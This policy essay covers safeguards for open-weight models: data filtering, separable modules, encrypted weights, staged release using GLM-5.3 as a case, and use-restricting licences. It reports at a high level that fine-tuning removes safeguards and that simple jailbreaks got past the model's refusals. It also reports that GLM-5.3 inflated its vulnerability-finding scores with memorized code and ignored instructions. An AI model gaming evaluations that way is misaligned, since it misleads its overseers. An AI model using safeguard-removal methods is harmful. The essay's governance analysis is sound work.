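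These are the most promising results of 2026 for weight-level safeguards, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on, or roughly the length of 15 to 20 books. The method would have to keep improving over several more increases in size before it became a serious obstacle for a professional team.

There is little evidence from developers of larger models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized Anthropic model. This lowered the model's score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its advantage over guessing, with no significant loss elsewhere. They did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse the effect.

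They also found that their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents did not help when they added it as a second check on the real training data. The resulting model scored slightly higher on harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. An intermediate tier should therefore judge filtering by testing the finished model, because the classifier's accuracy can be misleading.

Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering did not work, and say that success may depend on how it is implemented. Comparisons are difficult because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed. "Filtering" can also refer to removing other kinds of content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering personal data and sexual content from a new language model's training text, and leaves filtering aimed at individual harms for the future. This would satisfy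 a tier that required only "safety filtering", even though it has little bearing on weapons.

A developer also has to filter the data before training starts, but can measure the model's capabilities, and so assign its tier, only after training. If the filter fails, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. A developer that expects to publish a model near the frontier would therefore have to plan for the intermediate tier from the start, perhaps by trying the filter on smaller models first.

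Developers of specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already make this choice. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants, and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Nobody yet knows whether the trends that Rathi and Radford saw in language models hold for biological models.

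Some object to filtering because of who else could use it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, points out that the same techniques can remove historical events or political viewpoints. If a filtered dataset is public, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing. This is a reason to keep any required filtering narrow and to have developers disclose the categories they removed, which they can do without publishing the blocklist.

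### Keeping a capability in a separate part

Filtering deprives everyone of the missing knowledge, including vaccine researchers. Separable modules could let developers withhold it from the public version only. In ordinary training, each example can adjust any of the model's weights, but gradient routing makes examples from a sensitive field mainly adjust a designated part of the model, which the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this for virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. After the researchers deleted the designated part and retrained the model on virology, its prediction error on text related to biological threats was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on general text.

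Shilov and colleagues improved the method and used it to confine knowledge of biology to one part of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After they removed that part, an attacker needed 92 million tokens of training to restore the model's biology. This was no better than strictly filtering the training data, but the strict filter also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

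Separable parts also make labelling mistakes less harmful than filtering does. Once a part has begun to specialise in biology, it tends to absorb what the model learns from biology articles that the classifier missed. With filtering, what the model learns from those articles spreads throughout the model.

In the largest test so far, which reached 5 billion parameters, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and trained each one on a separate field (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). Their main experiment used 800 million parameters and covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its field, and this remained true as the models grew. One training run could produce every combination of fields, whereas filtering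 the training data would require a new run for each.

When half the training data had no labels, the modular model had a large advantage over the filtered one. In the fields targeted for exclusion, it performed only as well as an unrestricted model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model performed as well as an unrestricted model 85% of the way through.

A developer could use this to publish the core model and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through a hosted service. The developer would have to guard the withheld modules as carefully as any closed model, because anyone who stole them could restore the missing capability at once. The evidence for durability is also limited. Roland and colleagues simulated an attacker with only about half a million tokens, and say that a larger budget would probably recover some of the ability. They have not tested how well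 the separation survives the later stages of training that every commercial model goes through, such as learning to follow instructions.

### Encryption and hardware locks

A developer could instead publish encrypted weights that only approved hardware can read. A chip with a protected area would prove to a key server that it was running approved software, receive the key and decrypt the weights inside that area. Users could send the model requests but could not copy or retrain it. They would need particular chips and would need to contact the key holder at least when starting the model.

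This would give the developer back much of its control over the model and remove many of the benefits of publishing the weights. A hospital could keep patient data on its own machines, but it would depend on the key holder to keep the model running. Researchers could not examine the model's internal workings, and people could not adapt it to a neglected language unless the approved software allowed it. Since users could not freely run and modify the model, it would not be open-weight in the usual sense. An intermediate tier could treat it as a hosted service that runs on the customer's premises.

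One person could also defeat the protection for everyone by extracting the weights from a single device and publishing an unlocked copy. A lock might make more sense for a single sensitive module, with the rest of the model openly available. Most users would then keep the benefits of open weights, and a failure of the lock would expose less.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Biological knowledge is well suited to filtering because the dangerous part is specialised. A model can be excellent at programming, translation or tutoring without any knowledge of how researchers modify viruses. Filtering makes the model less useful mainly to biologists, and a developer can reduce that loss by giving them a separate version.

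Hacking skill overlaps much more with the skills people want from a model. Someone looking for a flaw in a program has to understand how it works, notice where its author made a false assumption, and test the idea. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs, and defenders do it to protect their systems. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the closely linked abilities for which it is still unknown whether filtering can help.

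Training GLM-5.3 to find security flaws also made it much better at exploiting them, so removing hacking manuals from the training data will probably not prevent a strong programming model from learning to hack. Removing enough code to prevent it would ruin the model for programming.

The results for hacking look better, but they measured only what models know about security. TAR brought scores close to chance on multiple-choice questions about the subject. Roland and colleagues confined cybersecurity research papers to a separate module and left ordinary code in the core model. Both experiments show that developers can restrict a model's knowledge of security, but neither tested whether the model could still break into a computer. Roland and colleagues caution that a clean separation may be impossible for abilities that overlap as heavily as hacking and ordinary coding.

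An intermediate tier can therefore reasonably require filtering or a separable module for biology, along with tests of how long the protection lasts. It has no comparable safeguard to require for hacking. If a model's hacking ability is too dangerous to publish, the developer can't yet remove the danger through training, but can keep the weights private or wait for defences to improve.

### Could a tier set a minimum cost of removal?

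An intermediate tier could set a minimum durability for safeguards, which DeepSeek's policy lacks. For example, it might require that restoring the dangerous ability take at least a certain amount of computing, data and expert time. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a realistic standard would aim to make removal difficult rather than impossible.

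The published measurements are still too inconsistent to supply a number. The table compares how much fine-tuning an attacker needed to restore knowledge in three experiments.

| Experiment | Model size | Filtered data | Safeguard added after training | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | 254 million | 85–92 million tokens | 13 million (RMU) | 92 million (separable part) |
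| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million (RMU on top of filtering) | 2.09 million (active suppression) |
| O'Brien and colleagues, biological threats | 6.9 billion | Substantial resistance up to 305 million | Less than a tenth as much | Not tested |

The figures for filtering differ by a factor of several hundred or more. The studies tested different models and filters, and used different texts in their attacks. They also defined success differently. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions, while the others measured how well the model predicted text. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that restored the knowledge fastest. A developer allowed to choose its own test could make almost any safeguard look durable.

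*TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation in this field and offers a common set of tests. It applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. A standard could build on a set like this as long as someone keeps adding new attacks, because a fixed list would encourage developers to train against those nine and neglect the rest.

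Tokens and steps are also poor units for a rule, though they are convenient for comparing methods in one laboratory. Thousands of extra steps may take an attacker only a few hours on rented computers. A standard should state the attacker's total budget, including the cost of obtaining suitable data and hiring people who understand it. It should also count a safeguard as having failed when the model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The experiments by Shilov and colleagues and by Glarou and Jaggi stop when the model matches an unfiltered one of the same size. A small model could still be harmless at that point, while a very large one might become dangerous long before reaching it.

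A more basic difficulty is that only one group has to pay to restore a capability, because it can then share the result. A cost of $200,000 would deter nearly every individual, but if one group paid it and uploaded the modified model, 1,000 people could download it without paying anything. A published dataset would have a similar effect, since attackers could reuse it on later models. Any required minimum cost of restoring a capability should therefore reflect what the best-funded group willing to share its work might spend, and regulators would have to raise it as data and computing became cheaper.

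No tester can prove that a stated cost is the minimum needed to remove a safeguard. If a skilled team spends $500,000 and fails, a cleverer team might still succeed for $5,000. The developer can honestly claim only that the safeguard withstood certain attacks up to a certain budget, so the rule should specify both the attacks and the budget. Some of the attacks should combine fine-tuning with information supplied in the prompt, a combination that defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tested. The rule should also require a test of the model's ordinary abilities, because otherwise a developer could pass by damaging the whole model.

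The developer would run the first tests, but should not be the only judge. Its staff know the safeguard best, but they also have the strongest reason to stop looking for flaws once it seems to work. Dombrowski and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta generally did not publish numerical estimates of its Llama models' dangerous capabilities. Outsiders cannot check a developer's claims without such figures.

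Independent organisations such as FAR.AI or Concordia AI could repeat the tests before release. They could do much of the biology testing with harmless substitutes such as WMDP. A government institute with security clearance would be better placed to check whether the results hold for hazardous material, because assembling a realistic dataset is itself dangerous. The testers would need access to an early version of the model, while the developer could still change the training data without wasting the whole training run.

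Public weights make the last stage of verification easier than it is for a closed model. After release, any competent laboratory can try to remove the safeguard for less than the developer said it would cost, and can publish the amount it spent without publishing the method or the modified weights. If an attempt succeeds, regulators and other developers could stop accepting that safeguard as grounds for publishing the next model, though this would not repair the copies already in circulation.

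## What does staged release achieve before the weights become public?

No training method yet removes a model's hacking ability without also spoiling its programming ability. A developer worried about such a model can keep the weights private permanently or publish them after a delay. During the delay, outsiders can test the model while the developer can still decide not to publish, and defenders can use it to fix weaknesses before attackers get it. Both benefits depend on who has access in the meantime, so a developer that shares the model with nobody learns little and doesn't help defenders.

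### The steps between private and public

Staged release widens access in steps, and most developers use some of these four:

| Stage | Who has the model | What the developer can learn | Can the developer go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | A few organisations, usually through the developer's servers | Dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards | Yes, by ending access |
| Hosted service | Customers with accounts | Common ways around refusals, unexpected uses | Yes, by closing accounts or the service |
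| Gated download | Approved applicants, who hold full copies | What people can do by modifying the weights | Only if every recipient deletes the files |
| Public weights | Anyone | Whatever users and researchers choose to report | No |

Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied how credible readers found the text and how well software could detect it, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But in August two computer scientists from Brown University published their own replica of the full model, so for the last part of OpenAI's planned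 timetable, the delay no longer kept such a model from the public.

GPT-2 was released in stages by model size, but the stages today are usually different kinds of access to one model. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, with hosted and downloadable access in between. She argues that each level strikes a different balance between outside scrutiny and control over misuse.

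Gated download is the weakest stage of this process. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept spreading, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

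The more people who receive the weights during a staged release, the more likely a leak becomes. Suppose each approved person has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, on purpose or through a stolen password. With 10 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. With 1,000 it is over 99%. A developer could therefore give the weights to a handful of laboratories with good security and still expect to keep control, but giving them to thousands of people who fill in a form amounts to publishing them after a short delay. An intermediate tier should treat such wide access as publication and require the developer to finish every other check before granting it.

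### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

The fullest test of staged release for a dangerous open-weight model came in August 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights before. (Concordia AI went on to write its open-weight framework with Z.ai, so he was not a distant observer.)

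Accounts differ on how widely people could use the model in those two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners have access, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model among Z.ai's ordinary services, with subscriptions from $18 a month. The most likely explanation is that Z.ai reserves the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners under a "trusted access" programme, as described in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

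Z.ai had built three layers of protection. One screened requests before they reached the model, another checked the purpose of a task while the model was working, and the third trained the model to refuse. *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, reports that Z.ai said at launch that only the model's own training would still work once the weights were open. From the day the weights were published, the trusted access programme could also no longer keep those exploit features from people who ran the model themselves.

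According to figures given at the launch of GLM-5.3, Z.ai and its partners reported 2,436 software vulnerabilities in 269 projects. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists the partners as researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Some of the flaws were in Android, Windows and macOS, and many had gone unnoticed for years.

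That number is weaker evidence about the two-week delay than it seems. Z.ai reported it on launch day, so the partners had found the flaws before the delay began, and Axios attributes the findings to Z.ai's GLM models in general. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article based on Z.ai's public register of the flaws, reports that the total was still 2,436 on 18 August and that a single company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56% of them. Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 by then. The other 2,383 were under embargo, which means the finders keep the details private while the software's maintainers prepare a fix.

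Z.ai published the weights ten days later, on 28 August. Unless disclosure sped up enormously in those ten days, most of the flaws were still under embargo when anyone could download a model that could find similar flaws. Some maintainers may already have had fixes ready. Others would have had to finish theirs before strangers found the flaws by running the same model on the same code, and those strangers could tell from Z.ai's announcement that the Linux kernel and Apache projects were worth searching.

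Z.ai also presumably learned more than it published. In its model card for the public weights, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai admits that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training and reports scores on three hacking benchmarks. The card gives no results from the safety assessment that Z.ai gave as its reason for waiting, so a downloader cannot tell what the testers tried, what they found, or what Z.ai changed as a result.

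The delay did not cover the whole model family, either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written while the main model's weights were still private, reports that Z.ai had already released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. Users had been trying Flash for some time on sites such as OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who made it. Such anonymous testing is a sort of staged release and probably a good way to collect candid reactions, but it does not help defenders who don't know which model to prepare for.

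### What outside testers found after publication

The first government assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, 20 days after the weights became public. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

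Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from general release in April because it could build complete exploits on its own. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find a previously unknown flaw in a web browser and confirmed in an isolated environment that the attack worked. In simulated tests, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

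Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only hosted models, so it gains if customers or lawmakers distrust open weights. *a year to fix security*, a programmer's blog post on jyn.dev, points out this motive but still accepts the conclusion. The exploit result deserves more trust than its source alone would justify. It fits CAISI's estimate, since Mythos Preview was about four months old when GLM-5.3 launched, and it fits Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 trailed the newer Mythos 5 by a wide margin.

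The comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret. Anthropic can surround Claude with filters and update them daily, while a downloaded GLM-5.3 has only its trained refusals, so some of the difference would exist between any hosted model and any public one. Someone who holds the weights also doesn't need clever prompts to get past those refusals. CAISI had made the same point about GLM-5.2 in July. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), reported that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that anyone hosting it could circumvent its safeguards. The 64% to 100% range does show that simple methods could still defeat GLM-5.3's refusals after two weeks of strengthening, which a tester could have discovered on the hosted version before 28 August.

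Securities Times (证券时报) covered Anthropic's report the next day. Its article included no response from Z.ai, but it mentioned the three layers and repeated Z.ai's warning that only one would survive publication. AsiaOne reported that Z.ai did not immediately comment on the next assessment either.

That one came from Irregular, an AI security firm, at the end of October. Its researchers tested the officially released weights on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them, code memorized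 in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced memorized code despite instructions not to. Its scores for finding flaws may therefore overstate its skill on unfamiliar software, and its failure to follow instructions is a risk to ordinary businesses that let it work unsupervised.

日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. The weights had been public for nine weeks by then. All four assessments contained information that would have been useful to the release decision, but they were published after it. CAISI's would have been published in time if Z.ai had waited five weeks after launch, instead of two, to release the weights.

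None of this proves that publishing was a mistake. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its weights came out, and that this weakens the case for banning such releases. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions but weak evidence about quieter harm, because victims can rarely tell which model, if any, helped write the code used against them, and a careful group may spend months inside a network before anyone notices.

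### How much time defenders get

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is a useful comparison because the model's weights stayed private. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company announced the model on 7 April 2026 and, instead of selling access, offered it for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Trusted organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. No publication date limited this work, but the head start ended 143 days after the announcement, when a comparable model became available for anyone to download.

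Moonshot AI had only four days between receiving the British and American institutes' preliminary findings on Kimi K3 and the model's publication date. That was perhaps enough time to cancel the release, but not to retrain the model or warn the owners of vulnerable software.

Longer early access gives defenders time to fix more flaws before the weights become public. Suppose they find a large set of flaws at the start and then fix half of those remaining every 90 days. They would have fixed about 10% after GLM-5.3's two weeks and about 67% after 143 days. The assumed rate is illustrative, and a company that updates its software automatically will fix flaws much faster than a factory running a ten-year-old controller. But at any plausible rate, software repair takes much longer than two weeks.

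After a flaw is found and fixed, the fix still has to be installed. jyn.dev argues that AI can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that installation is the hard part that remains. Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase for the same reason. A published fix can even increase the risk to people who are slow to install it, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. A developer that wants to claim its delay protected people should count, or at least estimate, the machines running the repaired software, not just the flaws reported.

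Delaying the release of the weights helps even if some defenders never finish their repairs. Fixing a widely used browser or operating system during the delay protects a great many people, and the most common software often has the best-organised maintainers. People sometimes argue that the developer might as well publish immediately because defenders will never be ready. That argument is stronger against long delays, because most of the software still unfixed by then belongs to owners who may never fix it.

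Waiting also disadvantages defenders outside the vetted group. Axios reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company turned to GLM-5.2 after guardrails kept American models from helping. *when guardrails go wrong* takes this as clear evidence that open models make defence easier. Z.ai argued similarly for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have the tools that closed developers give to a chosen few. By mid-September, according to 证券时报, 100 security companies had connected GLM models to their products and operations.

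But much of that benefit was available without public weights. Under a programme called Open Source Shield, Z.ai offered to audit selected free software projects and give their maintainers access to the model. A hosted version with looser filters for verified defenders would also have helped a company in Hugging Face's position, if it could get approval before the emergency. Public weights help most when a defender can't send its data to Z.ai or can't wait for approval.

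### The most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines Lab proposed a general rule for such decisions in July 2026, shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared. At each step, the developer should "choose the most open option the evidence supports" and use the results of one release to inform the next. The evidence has to show whether the model is safe, including without its guardrails, and, separately, whether the world is ready for it. Readiness means that organisations can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and that researchers have developed defensive tools that use capable models.

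The company acknowledges that widening access under its plan lets defenders learn to cope with capable models by working with them, but also reaches more people who might misuse them. It suggests intermediate steps such as monitored access through a developer's servers, hosted fine-tuning and vetting of defenders. It also warns that the stages have to move quickly, because what defenders learn from one model soon goes out of date.

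Hosted fine-tuning is the most informative of these steps for open weights, because while the developer still holds the only copy, outsiders can look for improvements that a downloader might make later. Z.ai's published account of its partners' work does not mention anything of this kind.

Thinking Machines' rule leaves open how much evidence is enough. Two developers could consider GLM-5.3 as it stood in August, with strong benchmark scores, thousands of embargoed flaws and no known attacks, and reach opposite decisions while both claiming to follow the rule. The rule also treats the release steps as points on one scale, although only the last, publishing the weights, is irreversible. Evidence of risk that is too weak to rule out a hosted service should therefore still count against publishing the weights. Thinking Machines has so far applied the rule to its Inkling models, which were not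 at the frontier and which it judged to add little risk, so nobody knows how it would decide a hard case.

The rule's one clear advantage over a fixed waiting period is that a model held back can become publishable later, as defences improve and other models change what attackers can already do. A developer may find it easier to withhold a model if the decision isn't permanent.

### If a rival publishes first

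The most practical objection to staged release is that a single developer cannot preserve the extra time it gives defenders. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that restricting Mythos mattered less as open models improved. In his reading, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had already concluded that nobody could limit powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. GLM-5.3 bore out the prediction within about two months.

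The restriction may still have been useful, since defenders had those 143 days because other developers needed that long to catch up. A rival's progress does change how long a delay is worth continuing. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model on day 20 of a 60-day wait, keeping the weights private for the remaining 40 days does little to protect anyone from hacking. The developer may still want to finish its tests, since its model could be cheaper to run, easier to retrain or more dangerous in some other field.

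A tier could allow a developer to end a delay early if another model has made the delay pointless, on two conditions. The other model's weights should already be available, because an announced release may never happen. Tests in the relevant risk area, with both models retrained in the same way, should also show that they are about equally dangerous. Without these conditions, every developer could cite the others' plans as a reason to release early.

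Commercial pressure to publish weights early may be weaker than it looks, because during a delay only the developer can sell the model and no inference host can undercut its prices. Z.ai had two weeks as the only seller, along with worldwide press coverage of a model supposedly too dangerous to release immediately. These benefits make a required delay cheaper to comply with. They also mean that outsiders can't judge a developer's caution by the length of its delay, since a company might choose the same two weeks to increase sales.

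### What a tier could require of the delay

Z.ai set a date for releasing the weights on launch day, before the assessment was complete, and kept to it. Nobody outside the company knows which result, if any, would have made it wait longer. A tier can improve on this by requiring the developer to publish its release conditions at the start and leave the date open.

For hacking, those conditions could combine a limit on the model's ability after worst-case retraining with a measure of progress in defence. They shouldn't depend on the model's refusals, because a downloader can remove them. The defence measure could, for example, be public fixes for 90% of the critical and high-severity flaws that testers found in widely used software. Z.ai's register listed 1,097 such flaws on 18 August. Even if all 53 disclosed findings had been among them, that share would have been under 5%.

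A target like that rewards a careless search, because a developer that searches harder finds more flaws and has to wait longer. An independent tester could avoid this by choosing which software to search and how much effort to spend on each project. Maintainers who never reply shouldn't be able to block a release indefinitely, so a flaw might stop counting after 90 days, a common limit for embargoes in the security industry.

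The minimum length of the hosted stage should depend on what the developer is waiting for. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out 34 days after the hosted launch, which suggests that about six weeks would give outside testers time to report and the developer time to respond. Repairing software takes closer to three months. Defences against biological risks take far longer to build, so for those risks the developer should use the stage only to test the model, with no presumption that the weights will be published afterwards.

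Early access should go first to people who can act on what they find. Z.ai's named partners were all Chinese, and Baptista and Chen describe Project Glasswing's partners as a consortium of Western companies, although both groups were searching software that people use worldwide. A tier could require a developer to include the maintainers of the affected programs, and national cyber agencies that can pass on warnings, in any country. The group should also include at least one tester with permission to fine-tune the model and to publish the findings without the developer's approval. Each extra participant raises the risk of a leak, so most should use the model on the developer's servers rather than receive the weights.

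Someone also needs the power to stop the release. The institutes that tested Kimi K3 could only publish their results and hope that Moonshot read them before releasing the weights. Until a law gives such institutes more authority, the developer has to create this power itself by requiring a named committee to review the outside findings before it approves publication. If the committee fails to decide, the developer should not release the weights. The same decision should cover smaller versions of a model, such as GLM-5.3 Flash, unless tests show that they lack the ability that caused the delay.

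## Can a licence restrict what people do with downloaded weights?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer refuse anyone a copy, but it can set legal conditions on how the weights are used. Developers have used licences to forbid weapons work, harassment and many other uses of open-weight models. A licence doesn't change what the model can do, so its effect depends on which users obey it and what the developer can do about those who don't.

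### How a use restriction is meant to work

Copyright law generally forbids people to copy or modify someone else's protected work without permission. A licence gives everyone that permission in advance, on certain conditions. If one condition is that nobody uses the model to write malware, anyone who does loses the permission, and the developer can in theory sue for copyright infringement.

The licence also has to cover redistribution. If a hobbyist fine-tunes the model and uploads the result, the next user may never learn of the ban on malware unless the licence requires the hobbyist to repeat it. DeepSeek's earlier custom licence, reproduced in the public database ScanCode LicenseDB, allowed people to release derivatives on different terms, provided those terms included at least the original use restrictions.

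Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 do not restrict what people use the weights for. The MIT licence that DeepSeek used for its R1 model lets anyone use, change and sell the model "without restriction", as long as they include the copyright notice and the licence text with each copy.

Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) grant similar freedoms but add a list of banned uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) compared 77 clauses from seven such licences. Some bans are very broad. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) cites the licence for Falcon 180B, which forbids using the model to harm "living beings in any way", a ban that would cover pest control if read literally.

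Some companies' licences combine safety rules with commercial ones. Meta's licence for Llama 3 and 4 includes a policy on prohibited uses. According to tianpan.co (2026), a software engineering blog, the licence also excludes companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. That limit affects only Meta's largest competitors and has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

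### Which licences developers choose

Most popular open-weight models have no use restrictions in their licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| Licence | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| Permissive, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT | 61.4% |
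| Custom, with use restrictions | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate policy on prohibited uses | 3.4% |
| Other explicit licences | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 15.0% |

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) surveyed 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face and found licences for almost 650,000, or about 38%. Less popular models are more likely to have no licence.

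Leading developers' licence choices have changed since January. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reported in September that Google and Meta had switched to Apache 2.0, while several Chinese developers near the frontier had become more restrictive. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell inference or fine-tuning to sign a commercial agreement. MiniMax M3's licence requires an agreement above a certain revenue and also prohibits some uses. These terms mostly protect the developer's income, so a more restrictive licence is not necessarily safer.

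### Why use bans conflict with open source

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, does not count a licence as open source if it restricts use in any field, so even a licence that bans only use for biological weapons would not qualify. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, similarly argues that the "Modified MIT" licences of some Kimi and Mistral models are neither open source nor MIT because of their changes.

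Some developers try to avoid the conflict by using a standard licence and publishing their bans separately. Alibaba does this with Qwen, whose models make up 19.2% of the 500 that Chae and colleagues studied. It released most of them under Apache 2.0 and has announced a usage policy, but neither the licence nor the documentation published with the models mentions it. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such a policy, because it already grants broad rights to use the model and lists all the conditions for redistributing it. A user accused of breaking the policy could cite the licence in their defence.

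Use restrictions also create practical problems. Company lawyers already know the standard licences, but they have to review each custom one separately. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) explains why a Japanese project chose Apache 2.0 for its language models. The developers doubted that people intent on misuse would obey a ban. They also worried that conscientious users would have to work out whether each project was allowed, and that some might abandon useful research because they could not be sure.

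This objection is strongest against long lists of vaguely worded bans. A short ban on helping to build biological weapons would rarely worry an honest user. A ban on hacking is harder to write, because a security tester and a criminal may ask the model to do the same thing. It would have to exempt authorised testing and define it clearly.

### Would a court enforce the terms?

A developer could try to enforce a use ban through copyright or contract law, but both are uncertain for model weights.

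Copyright would be the stronger basis because it binds people who never agreed to the licence. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026) cites *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case in which an American appeals court upheld open-source licences under copyright law. People had written the software in that case, whereas training sets a model's weights automatically. Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than code to qualify for copyright because the law requires a human author. There is no settled precedent on whether copyright protects weights. If it does not, people don't need the developer's permission to copy them, and conditions attached to that permission lose most of their force.

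A contract can be enforced without copyright, but it generally binds only those who accept it. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making sure visitors notice them. According to its Hugging Face record, *GLM-5.3* is not gated, so anyone can download it without first clicking to accept its terms. A developer that wants a contract with each user would have to add that step, and would still have no contract with people who got the files elsewhere.

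Suppose a developer's licence bans using its model to write malware, and a start-up accepts the licence. The start-up fine-tunes the model and uploads its version without the ban, and a stranger uses that version to write malware. Under contract law, the developer could probably sue the start-up for dropping the ban, but not the stranger, who never agreed to the licence. If copyright protects the weights, the developer could sue the stranger too, because the start-up had no right to grant broader permission than it had received.

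The developer would still have to show that the stranger's model is a derivative of its own. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Kurdish speech models, notes that no court has decided what counts as a derivative. A fine-tuned model is probably the easiest case. It is less clear whether a restriction covers a new model that someone trained on the first model's answers without copying its weights.

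The law may also vary between countries. An analysis on the legal site Just Security explains that breaking such a licence may amount to copyright infringement in China. This could help Chinese developers sue companies with a business there, but it would do little against an anonymous user in another country.

Even a developer with a strong legal claim has to find out that somebody broke the terms, which is hard without usage records from downloaded copies. It then has to identify the person responsible and find assets worth suing for.

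These obstacles matter less for an established company. Its use of a model is often visible in its products, it has money to lose, and its customers may ask whether it has the right to use what it sells. It may follow even a licence that a court would not enforce, because complying costs less than a dispute. A ransomware gang already risks prison, so the threat of a licence lawsuit adds almost no deterrent.

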